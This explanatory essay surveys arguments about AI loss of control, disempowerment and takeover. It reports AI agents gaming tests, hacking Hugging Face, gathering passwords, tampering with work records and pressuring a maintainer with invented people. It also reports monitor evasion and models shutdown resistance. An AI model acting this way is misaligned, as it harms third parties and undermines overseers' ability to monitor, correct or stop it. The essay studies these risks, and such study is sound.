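The robot waits because its aim is to help the human. She still switches it off 20% of the time, as in the first example, but now she does so only when going ahead would have hurt her. Waiting is worth 20 more than going ahead because it avoids a 20% chance of losing 100.

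Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a general version. If the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action would be good or bad. The proof assumes that the robot treats the human's decision as information about what she wants. A robot that treated being switched off as unrelated to whether the action is good would have no reason to prefer waiting.

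But humans make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability m, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 80 − 100m, and the robot waits only if she is wrong less than 20% of the time. If the robot is instead 99% sure the action is good, going ahead is worth 98 and waiting is worth 99 − 100m, so it waits only if she is wrong less than 1% of the time. The doctors who reviewed CORA's answers were wrong far more often than that.

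*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates this weakness. A robot that is too certain of what an irrational human wants has less incentive to let her switch it off. Sometimes the robot would be right to refuse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. But to the system itself, mistaken certainty looks the same as justified certainty. Systems also tend to become more certain as they learn, so their incentive to defer shrinks as they become more capable.

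The game also assumes that the hardest part is already solved: the robot aims at the human's good, which developers don't yet know how to guarantee. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer the game as a reason to design systems that are uncertain about their objectives, and it is convincing for that purpose. It is little help in predicting how a system will behave if training has already given it some other goal.

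### Multiplying Carlsmith's premises

Carlsmith broke the takeover argument into six premises about the years up to 2070 and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true. The systems he has in mind can outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or political strategy. They also make plans and understand what gaining power over people would let them do.

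| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use do seek power in this way, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
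| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

The final figure of about 5% was his estimate in April 2021. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%.

None of the individual numbers looks extreme, but changing them changes the result a lot. Raising the two 40% figures to 80% would quadruple it, to about 21%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the results ranged from about 1% to about 40%. The first two premises also look much more likely to be true now than they did in 2021. Treating both as certain and keeping his other figures gives about 10%.

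Multiplying the probabilities of many premises can also make the estimate too low. People rarely give any premise a probability near 100%, so adding premises tends to push the total down. A catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises were false, so the product is a lower bound on the probability of a catastrophe from power-seeking AI. Carlsmith considers both problems and admits two more general doubts. His story is very specific, and specific stories about the future are usually wrong. Also, most of the people he discusses it with are friends and colleagues who already worry about it.

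The table is more useful for finding where people disagree. Carlsmith's own hope lies mostly in the third, fourth and fifth premises. A trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would be terrible but very far from the end of human power. He expects "warning shots" before then, smaller failures that frighten people into acting. Nuclear accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power, and governments have largely avoided human cloning. Recovery would be harder if AI improved very fast, or if cautious developers fell behind reckless ones.

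### Acting without permission in 2026

The closest thing to a warning shot so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, on ExploitGym, a difficult set of cybersecurity problems. Each agent was meant to work alone and without access to the open internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to exchange messages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. They got into its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

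Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Many of them had tasks with no legitimate solution and were looking for another way to get a passing score. They already had answers they could have submitted, but they believed the scoring software would also check how they had found them. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that software worked. OpenAI had not included such a check, so the attack was pointless.

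OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group. No developer had given them this goal. The agents sought passwords and access because these help with many tasks, including cheating on a test. This fits Omohundro's argument better than any evidence researchers had when he wrote it.

Some agents, however, read the messages, judged the attack unethical and refused to take part. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead when another agent sent it the word "GO", which it treated as authorisation.

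The incident is much weaker evidence about a takeover, because the agents seem to have had no aim beyond the test score. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, although they did try to tamper with the records of their own work. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

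People also regained control. An OpenAI security alert flagged suspicious activity on 19 July, and the next day the company connected it to the attack. It then locked away the model mainly responsible. By the strict definition, this was a serious failure of control but not a loss of it, since people could stop the agents once they knew what was happening. They could have known sooner, because the attack on Hugging Face had begun eight days earlier, and in late May an OpenAI team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet.

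OpenAI had left many of its usual safeguards off during the test. When it later ran models with the instructions and software that ChatGPT's customers get, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold in some conditions. This result is more reassuring about ChatGPT than about the models that a company uses internally before release.

Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI to review more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and they warn that these agents were often unreliable. They did not examine whether OpenAI's remedies would work. According to The Decoder, METR, the research organisation where two of the three researchers work, wants future investigations to examine whether agents would have done something more severe in other circumstances. The takeover argument depends on the answer, which nobody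 has established for the July agents.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem a few weeks later. It ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, and its *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 actions outside the permitted scope, in ten of the runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

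Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, but the rate varied widely between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten, in 43 runs (about 21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for one, in 35 runs. These figures are rough because the runs were not fully independent. One agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) calls this kind of conduct, which AISI found in its agents, "genie behavior". The term fits because a genie grants the wish as worded and ignores what the person would obviously have ruled out. AISI had not told the agents to deceive anyone, but it hadn't told them not to either, because it thought that models trained to behave well wouldn't need the instruction.

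AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. The agents did not break out of the test environment. Some runs contained an error that made the task look impossible by permitted means, but agents also misbehaved in some runs without it. AISI can't yet say whether the agent knew it was dealing with real people. It found no evidence of real-world harm, and it stopped everything within an hour of the first alert, about three days after the behaviour began.

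Both tests gave models hacking tasks, the setting most likely to produce unauthorised hacking, so we can't infer from them how often an agent that books flights or writes reports would do something similar. But they show that current systems can pursue a goal well beyond what their operators permitted and get past some of the barriers in the way. There is no evidence that an agent in either test tried to make itself impossible to switch off, or that it could have.

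### A window that is closing

OpenAI could work out why its agents attacked Hugging Face because its models write out much of their reasoning before they act. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and other software can scan it for signs of trouble. OpenAI had not scanned the July tests. When it did so afterwards, it found that the scanning software would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

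The models OpenAI released next are harder to monitor in this way. In its documentation for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. It concluded that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions.

In most of the tests behind that conclusion, OpenAI had instructed Astra to evade monitoring. The tests are evidence that Astra can do this, but they don't show that it does so without being asked. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety restrictions. This is good news, but part of the evidence for it comes from monitoring the model, which now works less well.

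Astra uses a design that lets the model do more of its computation internally, without writing it out. Several safety experts were more worried that other companies would copy this design and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all, according to Fortune (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has also said that monitoring models by reading their reasoning may become less effective, Business Today reported.

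Of the four powers, people would lose the ability to see what a system does but keep the abilities to correct it and to switch it off. The loss still matters because, in the shutdown calculation, the system gained by resisting only if its chance of getting away with it was above 85%, and monitoring does much to keep that chance low.

### Wang's warning

On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's superintelligence laboratory, published the essay "Superintelligence is Arriving" on X. He wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta AI Chief Warns Humanity About Risks of Rapid Superintelligence*. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research faster. He found it equally hard to imagine controlling a system 1,000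 times smarter than people in every field.

Wang's main evidence was a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 160 years. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had said two days earlier that he and Claude had found the proof. Common Dreams described the claim as unverified. Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* reported that the proof had passed several computer checks, and that Scientific American had found independent mathematicians who thought it almost certainly valid. Wang argued that AI research is much less demanding than proving the hypothesis, so AI will soon be able to automate it.

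If the proof holds up, it is impressive evidence that AI systems can become extremely capable, but it isn't evidence about their goals. A system that proves theorems for a mathematician and stops when he closes the program is under his control in every sense that matters here. Wang gave no new experiment or incident showing that a system would resist correction. His warning is a judgement, and running a leading laboratory gives him both good information and a reason to believe that his product is about to change the world.

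ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) quotes a follow-up post in which Wang wrote that "this path is not inevitable". He criticised colleagues who treat superintelligence as certain and ask only how to make it safe.

### Does intelligence bring a drive to dominate?

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, thinks the takeover scenario confuses intelligence with ambition. In "Don't Fear the Terminator", a 2019 article in Scientific American, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people and other social animals want to dominate because evolution favored those who did. In their view, an AI system would have no survival instinct or wish for power unless someone built these in, because it does not evolve by competing for food and mates.

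This is a good answer to films about vengeful robots, but Omohundro's argument doesn't depend on a survival instinct. In the shutdown example, the system had no preference about its own survival. It disabled the switch because it couldn't earn the 100 while turned off. In a 2019 online debate with Russell, LeCun replied that designers could include safeguards in a system's objective, and that it would be very foolish to build a powerful machine without them.

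The disagreement is therefore about engineering. LeCun expects developers to notice bad behaviour in weak systems and fix it, as they do with other machines. Omohundro would agree that explicit countermeasures can work, since the drives he describes are only tendencies.

The events of July 2026 support both sides to some extent. The agents sought access and passwords although nobody had designed them to want either, which counts against LeCun. But such behaviour was far rarer with the ordinary safeguards that OpenAI had left off, as he would predict. His position would be weaker if safeguards that work on today's systems stopped working on systems that can tell when people are testing them.

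### Most goals, but whose goals?

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems would seek power. The best-known result is in "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In a simplified example, a robot can turn left into a single room or right into a corridor that leads to three others. If its goal is to reach one of the four rooms, and each is equally likely to be the goal, turning right is best for three goals out of four. Being switched off is like entering the single room, because it leaves the system with no other options.

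David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues in "What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show" (2024) that such theorems fall well short of supporting the fear of a takeover. The example shows two of the gaps. First, three of the robot's four possible goals favor turning right, but developers don't choose goals at random. If they train the robot to go to the room on the left, the other three goals don't matter. Second, turning right only keeps the robot's own options open. A robot that prefers a corridor to a dead end has not tried to take options away from anyone else, let alone disempower humanity.

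These problems are serious for anyone who offers the theorems as proof. They matter less for Carlsmith, who deliberately avoids relying on models of perfectly rational agents and gives the crucial premises about goals and power probabilities of only 40% to 65%. His argument requires that some systems end up with a goal that power serves well enough to be worth seizing. Thorstad's objection is a reason to ask for evidence that real systems develop such goals. The July agents are evidence that real systems seek access they were not given, but the further claim that systems would seize power over people still rests on argument.

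### How fast could AI improve itself?

In "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" (2024), Thorstad also argues that the case for an explosive rise in machine intelligence depends on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth. Research usually gets harder as it advances, because people find the easy ideas first. Economists led by Nicholas Bloom estimated that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

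A simple model shows when AI that builds better AI could lead to an intelligence explosion. Suppose that building the next generation of AI takes a year, and that each generation does research twice as fast as the one before. If each new generation also takes twice as much work, a new one arrives every year and there is no explosion. If it takes three times as much work, the wait grows to 18 months, then 27. If it takes only one and a half times as much, the wait shrinks to nine months, then less than seven, and in the model an infinite number of generations would fit within four years.

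An intelligence explosion depends on AI getting better at AI research faster than the research gets harder, and nobody knows whether it will. Those who expect an explosion can argue that chips kept improving because companies kept hiring, and that a company could run millions of copies of an AI researcher. Thorstad can reply that adding researchers doesn't speed up some steps, such as building factories or waiting for a large experiment to finish. Wang predicts that AI will soon advance rapidly, but Wang's essay lists experimentation among the remaining obstacles, according to Free Press Journal.

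If Thorstad is right about speed, the takeover argument is weaker but still stands, because Carlsmith doesn't assume a sudden jump. Slow progress would give people more warning shots and more time to respond to them, which makes his fourth and fifth premises less likely. It wouldn't help much if a system behaved well until a takeover was likely to succeed, or if companies saw the warnings but were too afraid of their competitors to slow down. An investigator of the July attack wrote in Planned Obsolescence that it was a major warning shot and might be the last one we get.

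### Estimates that differ by a factor of fifty

Experts disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%, according to Common Dreams. The same article quotes the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, who thinks there is no risk of superintelligence arriving and that the danger comes from the people who control the software.

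Larger groups are just as divided. In "Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI" (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers. The median respondent gave about a 5% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least 10%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record on short-term political and economic questions, put it at 0.38%, less than one-fiftieth of the top of Hinton's range.

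The estimates differ partly because the questions do. Extinction is a narrower outcome than permanent loss of power, and an estimate of the risk by 2070 should be lower than one with no end date. The people answering also differ. Most of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted did not reply, and those who worry about AI may have been more willing to respond. AI experts know more about the technology, but people who think it will change the world are more likely to choose the field. Superforecasters have a better forecasting record, but that record comes from questions that resolved within a year or two.

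Averaging these numbers would not produce a reliable one. A weather forecaster who gives a 5% chance of rain on hundreds of days can check whether it rained on about one in 20 of them. Nobody can check a forecast of AI takeover this way, so a figure of 5% mostly reflects how convincing someone finds the steps of the argument.

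## How the two concerns differ, and who holds control in each

An inquiry can measure harm from today's software, for example by counting the false debts that a benefits agency has sent out, but nobody can check a forecast of takeover by a superintelligent AI against past takeovers. Gradual disempowerment falls between these two concerns, because it would grow out of ordinary delegation but could leave people as powerless as a takeover would.

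*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. The table compares both with the existing delegation of decisions to machines.

| | Delegation today | Gradual disempowerment | Abrupt loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whose goals does the system pursue?** | Those of the company or agency using it | Its owners' at first, later whatever competition rewards | Its own, which nobody intended |
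| **Does it resist correction?** | No, though people who profit from it may | No, but doing without it becomes too costly | Yes |
| **How fast does it happen?** | It is already here and spreads year by year | Over years or decades | Perhaps too fast for people to respond |
| **Can people reverse it?** | Usually, though some of the harm is permanent | Only while they have a realistic way to regain influence | No |
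| **Who suffers?** | Mostly workers, claimants and users | Most people, possibly including owners in the end | Nearly everyone, including owners and developers |
| **What is the evidence?** | Inquiries, court cases, surveys and experiments | Economic reasoning and historical comparisons | Theory, plus tests and incidents involving weaker systems |

Most of the first column describes things that have happened, while the other two columns describe what would happen if the arguments for those scenarios are correct.

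A chief executive can sincerely fear a takeover and still profit from delegation, partly because of the difference shown in the row on who suffers. A delivery company gains from the arrangement that leaves its couriers waiting unpaid, so it has little selfish reason to change it. But its owners would lose everything in a takeover, along with everyone else.

Chin also distinguishes harms caused by a system failing at something people want from harms caused by it succeeding at something they don't want. Robodebt's averaging was bad at finding real debts, and a more accurate method would have spared many people. A takeover would require an extremely capable system. Making AI more capable could therefore reduce some present harms while increasing the danger of a takeover. Better AI wouldn't necessarily help the courier, whose dispatch app already does what the company wants.

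### Do the owners hold control?

Links' *The silent bomb*, a Marxist essay from 2026, accepts that people could lose control of AI systems but calls this "just the tip of the iceberg". It asks who owns the systems, who directs them and whose interests they serve. Ranking algorithms decide what people see, platforms turn their attention into profit, and generative tools write and decide on their behalf. The essay argues that the same few corporations own all of these systems and use them to make people accept capitalist values.

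The essay's best evidence comes from the AI companies. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down, and several rivals agreed. Links takes this as an admission that no company can stop alone, because whoever slows down will lose to competitors. If so, the problem is ownership and competition, since the executives already know the risks. A version of the essay in Savage Minds goes further and names a single cause for both individuals losing control over their own minds and humanity possibly losing control over AI. That cause is the absence of collective ownership and democratic oversight.

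The claim about competition is plausible, and it has the same structure as the game between the two lenders. But private ownership can't be the only cause, because an elected government ran Robodebt and no shareholder profited from its false debts. One could reply that the scheme lacked democratic oversight. That is true, since officials misled the Ombudsman, but it makes oversight more important than ownership. A publicly owned AI laboratory could also race against other countries' laboratories, and it could just as easily train a system with goals that nobody intended.

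Some AI experts also worry more about owners than about machines. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey, asked them to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One thought the most pressing current risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Another pointed to structural harms that build up slowly. These are selected answers, so they don't show how common either opinion is.

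John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), worries about something that a change of owner might not fix. He uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in public decisions and how well they can understand them. He explicitly leaves out the case where computers seize power and use it for their own ends. His argument has two premises:

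- Legitimate public decisions must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
- Growing reliance on algorithms limits how far people can do either.

He concludes that growing reliance on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of public decisions, even if the decisions themselves get better.

Danaher illustrates this with an Amazon warehouse. An algorithm puts each item on whatever shelf has space, so a novel may end up beside a toaster. Workers know this saves space and time, but they can't find anything unless a computer plots their route. A shop can reasonably run its warehouse like this, but Danaher thinks a state that taxes and punishes people owes them more. If a program picks out likely tax evaders, people must be able to examine and challenge the factors it uses, not just be told what it does.

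Danaher gives three reasons why it's difficult to write programs that people can understand. Companies and governments keep many algorithms secret, machine learning produces rules that even programmers struggle to interpret, and each new program is built on many others written by different people.

Danaher also considers the objection that the real rulers are the people who commission and write the programs. He replies that a system may become too complicated even for them. Even if it didn't, he argues, rule by a small group of experts would have its own legitimacy problem. He contrasts his concern with that of the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who asked mainly who owns and controls the code.

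The Dutch risk model fits Danaher's argument well, since officials saw a parent's score but not the reasons for it. Robodebt fits it badly, because income averaging is simple arithmetic that people could have understood if the department had explained it. Human officials can be opaque too, and Danaher admits that algorithms may catch more tax evaders and could be less biased than people. He therefore doubts that simply blocking them is the right response.

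### Winner's problem with the steering

Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, thought the question of who owns a technology often comes too late. In *Autonomous Technology* (Winner, 1977), he argued that people come to want what their tools are good at providing. He called this "reverse adaptation" and defined it as "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means".

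One of his examples is speed reading. People read for many reasons, including to think about what they have read, and reading slowly can help with that. A course that measures words per minute turns reading into a way of taking in as much information as possible. Its students may then judge their own reading by speed, though nobody forces them to. Similarly, a delivery company that wants satisfied customers might buy software that measures minutes per delivery. Ten years later, its managers might treat short delivery times as the goal and see a courier who stops to help a customer up the stairs as a problem.

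Winner wrote that someone is at the wheel of modern technology, though readers sometimes take him to mean that nobody steers it. He saw the trouble in the relationship between the driver and the car. Few people take part in a large technical system from choosing its goal to judging the result. Most only consume what it produces or operate one piece of it.

The question Winner considered most important, quoted in The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy*, is whether certain conditions govern an advanced technological society regardless of who holds power. He asked "What governs?" instead of "Who governs?". A Society Pages summary of his work describes how such conditions can build up. Cars need roads, petrol and traffic control, and each of these needs further systems to support it. People commit themselves to the whole network gradually, without realising how hard it will be to get out,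 a process Winner called "technological drift".

Winner argued that the technological order is badly made, which is a different complaint from saying that the wrong people are using it. If he is right, giving it to new owners won't help much.

### What would settle the dispute

The most direct test of who is in control would be to change the owner and keep the system. Suppose a group of couriers buys the delivery platform and runs it as a cooperative with the same software. If they soon pay for waiting time and relax the delivery target, the old owners were in control. If they instead begin to judge each other by minutes per delivery, that supports Winner's view. The test would work only if the cooperative had no faster rival, because otherwise it might keep the target just to survive.

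Twitter provides a weak version of this test. Its ranking already favoured right-wing posts in 2020, before Elon Musk bought the company, and still did in 2023. That the tendency survived a change of owner counts slightly in Winner's favour. But the old and new owners both made money from advertising, so both had a reason to reward engagement. A publicly funded platform would be a better comparison.

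Dated records could also help to distinguish the two views. Winner's theory predicts that an organisation's aims change after it adopts a tool, while the ownership view holds that the aims come first and the tool serves them. The Robodebt records support the ownership view, because the government wanted the savings before it had the system.

Danaher's claim needs a different test. Someone could ask a company to explain a sample of its software's decisions, then check the explanations by changing the inputs. If the engineers' explanations were regularly wrong, the company could still replace the software but would be much less able to correct it. In the OECD survey, more than a quarter of the managers who used such tools said they couldn't follow the tools' logic.

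The race between AI companies is the most important case and the hardest to interpret. About 1,400 engineers at major AI companies have signed a petition for tools and international mechanisms to regulate the pace of development, according to Links. If executives and staff all want to slow down and still can't, the owners are not fully in control either, but if the stated wish to slow down is insincere, the owners are in control. Outsiders would need to see internal plans to know which is true.

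In the cases of the courier and the Robodebt claimant, the evidence favours the view that owners and officials hold control. The delivery company could change the pay at any time, and the government did end the averaging. Winner's account better fits gradual disempowerment, in which owners keep their legal rights but pressure from AI-run competitors shapes what they want. Marx's account allows for this too, because he wrote in *Capital* that competition acts on each capitalist as an external force. Neither view describes a takeover, in which owners would lose control along with everyone else.

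### When dependence becomes permanent

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 8 October 2026) examines how AI could lead to human extinction, a permanent collapse of civilisation or permanent disempowerment. Its definition of permanent disempowerment offers a way to distinguish that outcome from ordinary dependence. Disempowerment is permanent only if humanity has lost both meaningful influence over its future and every realistic means of restoring that influence. This could happen even if people remained numerous, healthy and rich.

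The courier has almost no influence over the app that directs him, but he can go to court, join a union or vote for a party that promises to change the law. Legislators in several countries have already made it easier for workers like him to claim employee rights. He may find all of these options slow and expensive, but they are realistic ways to regain influence, so even if millions of couriers were in his position, that would not be permanent disempowerment.

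A benefits system could come closer. Suppose a future agency uses AI to calculate every payment and has dismissed the officers who could do it by hand. If the AI starts making serious mistakes, the agency can't simply switch it off, because people need the money. But if parliament could hire and train new officers within three years, the country is dependent on the AI but not permanently disempowered. Claimants might suffer badly during those three years, and some would never recover.

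Suppose an AI system runs a shipping company, and the last human managers left years ago. The board's legal right to dismiss the system gives it some control if it can hire managers from a rival and survive two bad years. It has much less control if every shipping company uses similar systems and nobody remembers how to run a fleet. Even then, governments could pay for people to learn the work again. The loss of control would become permanent only if people could also no longer make governments, courts and armies act for them.

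It is hard to decide what counts as "realistic". A revolution is a means of restoring influence, but few people would want to rely on one. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that a failure to recover by a certain date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. People could therefore probably never confirm permanent disempowerment while they still had time to prevent it. The distinction is more useful for rejecting claims that it has already happened, and for identifying what people need to keep, such as trained staff and courts that can enforce their decisions.

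It also shows why a forecast that counts only disasters may be too low. In simplified form, their formula for the total risk is

total risk = p(1 − Q) + g

Here p is the probability that AI contributes to a catastrophe affecting all of civilisation, Q is the probability that humanity avoids a permanent loss if such a catastrophe happens, and g is the probability of a permanent loss without one. Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate these numbers, but if, for example, p is 10%, Q is 80% and g is 3%, the total probability of a permanent loss is 0.10 × (1 − 0.80) + 0.03 = 0.05, or 5%. Counting only the losses that follow a catastrophe would give 2%, which is less than half of the total.

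### "Machines already control us"

The word "control" has two senses in this debate. When people say that an app controls a courier, they mean that he has to follow its instructions, but the company still controls the app. In a takeover, nobody would control the system. Some critics mix the two senses when they argue that machines already control people, so superintelligence would be nothing new. O'Shei's reply to Altman comes close to this argument.

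This difference matters to a courier when he wants something to change, though on an ordinary evening it may not, since he lacks control either way. A court can order the company to change its software, and the company has offices, bank accounts and directors who could face prison. The company also still needs couriers. A system that had escaped human control might not need anyone, and a court might have no way to make it comply.

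The critics do have good grounds for the weaker claim that governments unable to make a delivery company explain its software will probably struggle to supervise a company that builds something far more powerful. But this is a reason to worry more about superintelligence.

### "We can always switch it off"

Sceptics of AI takeover often point out that computers have off switches. Sienicki and Sienicki agree that shutting a system down is often practical and effective. It works if people notice the danger in time, can reach the parts that matter, and can stop them without causing something worse. Today's systems usually meet these conditions, but future ones may not.

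Finding all the parts is harder when they are spread out. Suppose a harmful process runs on 20 machines owned by different companies, and each company has a 95% chance of stopping its own machine in time. If their chances are independent, the probability that all 20 stop is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

Shutting down 20 machines separately, each with 95% reliability, is a poor safeguard if one surviving copy can carry on. But a process spread across many machines may still be controllable. If a single operator could cut off all 20 at once with the same 95% reliability, the chance of success would be 95%. Whether the off switch works therefore depends on decisions people make long before they need it.

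Switching off an AI system may also come too late. If the system has sent thousands of wrong payment instructions and banks have acted on them, shutting it down prevents new mistakes but does not reverse the earlier ones. Dependence is another problem, since a hospital may be able to disconnect a system but be unwilling to do so while patients rely on it.

None of this requires a system that resists. If a system did resist, its past obedience would be weak evidence of future obedience, since it might only have been waiting for a better chance. Past successful shutdowns are much better evidence about next year's systems, if these are similar to this year's, than about systems that can plan around a shutdown. Future systems may still be possible to switch off, because engineers can design for shutdown and organisations can practise it.

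### How today's delegation could help a takeover

To prevent people from stopping it, an AI system would need access to accounts, money and other computers. Delegation can provide this access in advance. If a company lets an AI agent pay its invoices and manage its passwords, the agent doesn't need to break into those systems. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a system's technical access can exceed what it is authorised to use, and that operators may expand its role over time. A safety test from the first month may therefore be a poor guide to what the system can access two years later.

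Habit would make misuse of that access harder to notice. A manager who has approved 500 sensible requests from an agent is less likely to read the next one carefully, and a request for wider access may look like all the others. Lost skills would matter later, when people had to do the system's work themselves while engineers repaired or replaced it.

These effects don't all work in the same direction. In the earlier shutdown example, people had a 20% chance of using the off switch, and the system gained by resisting only if it had more than an 85% chance of success. Suppose people become so dependent on the system that the chance of a shutdown falls to 5%. Leaving the switch alone is now worth 95 to the system. Resisting takes 5 off its payoff, so even certain success would be worth only 95. The system behaves well because it gains nothing by resisting, now that people have almost stopped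 trying to correct it.

Then something goes wrong, and the chance of a shutdown rises to 50%. Leaving the switch alone is now worth only 50 to the system, so it gains by resisting if its chance of success is above 55%. Years of delegation may have raised that chance from, say, 50% to 70%. In this model, the most dangerous moment comes when people try to take the task back, and they would have had no warning because the system had behaved well for years.

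The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how much delegation increases the risk of a takeover. Much of today's delegation probably doesn't increase it at all. Robodebt's averaging, for example, gave no future AI system any access. A superintelligent system might also get all the access it needed without help, and then today's delegation habits would matter mostly for less capable systems. Experience with delegation could also reduce the danger, if organisations learn from small failures to limit access and practise working without AI.

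### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

If delegation today can contribute to a later loss of control, people who worry about one have some reason to care about the other. Many critics nevertheless see the two concerns as competing for attention. Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, reports this complaint from Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, lists data centres and AI in warfare among the neglected problems, and notes that technology executives are getting very rich in the meantime. The complaint dates back to at least 2023, when a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday and discuss actual risks. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) replies to that editorial.

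Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of existential risk makes the public care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total, most of them American and 1,500 British. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

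People who read about existential threats became more likely to think that AI could cause them, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their ratings for immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the rise in the third could be chance after accounting for the number of hypotheses tested. Every group in the third experiment thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

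In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential threats rated the expected impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference fell just short of statistical significance after the same kind of correction. The third experiment, which had more participants, found a small, statistically insignificant change in the opposite direction. Hoes and Gilardi conclude in their results that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a more careful claim than their title makes.

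Participants in the experiments read a few headlines once and answered straight away. Months of daily coverage might have a different effect. The main results are also ratings, and a person can rate two risks as serious without choosing between them, whereas a minister has to decide which bill gets parliamentary time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, says that the findings count against a simple version of the distraction theory, in which individuals stop caring about present harms. It treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question. It also cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI make documented harms less visible.

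To test this, researchers could track how much money and staff time regulators and research funders spend on each concern, and whether spending on present harms falls when talk of extinction increases. A fall alone would not prove that one caused the other, because governments cut budgets for many reasons. There are some signs that attention to superintelligence hasn't displaced all other concerns. California passed its law on automated dismissal in September 2026, and the European Commission accused TikTok over its feed that November, while newspapers were publishing many warnings about superintelligence. Both might have gone further if there had been fewer such warnings.

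Some critics also question the motives behind the warnings. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, says the AI industry has imposed the extinction story. An executive who says his product could end the world is also calling it very powerful, which may please investors. But a warning can be self-serving and still true, so his motives are a reason to look for evidence from people who don't profit from it.

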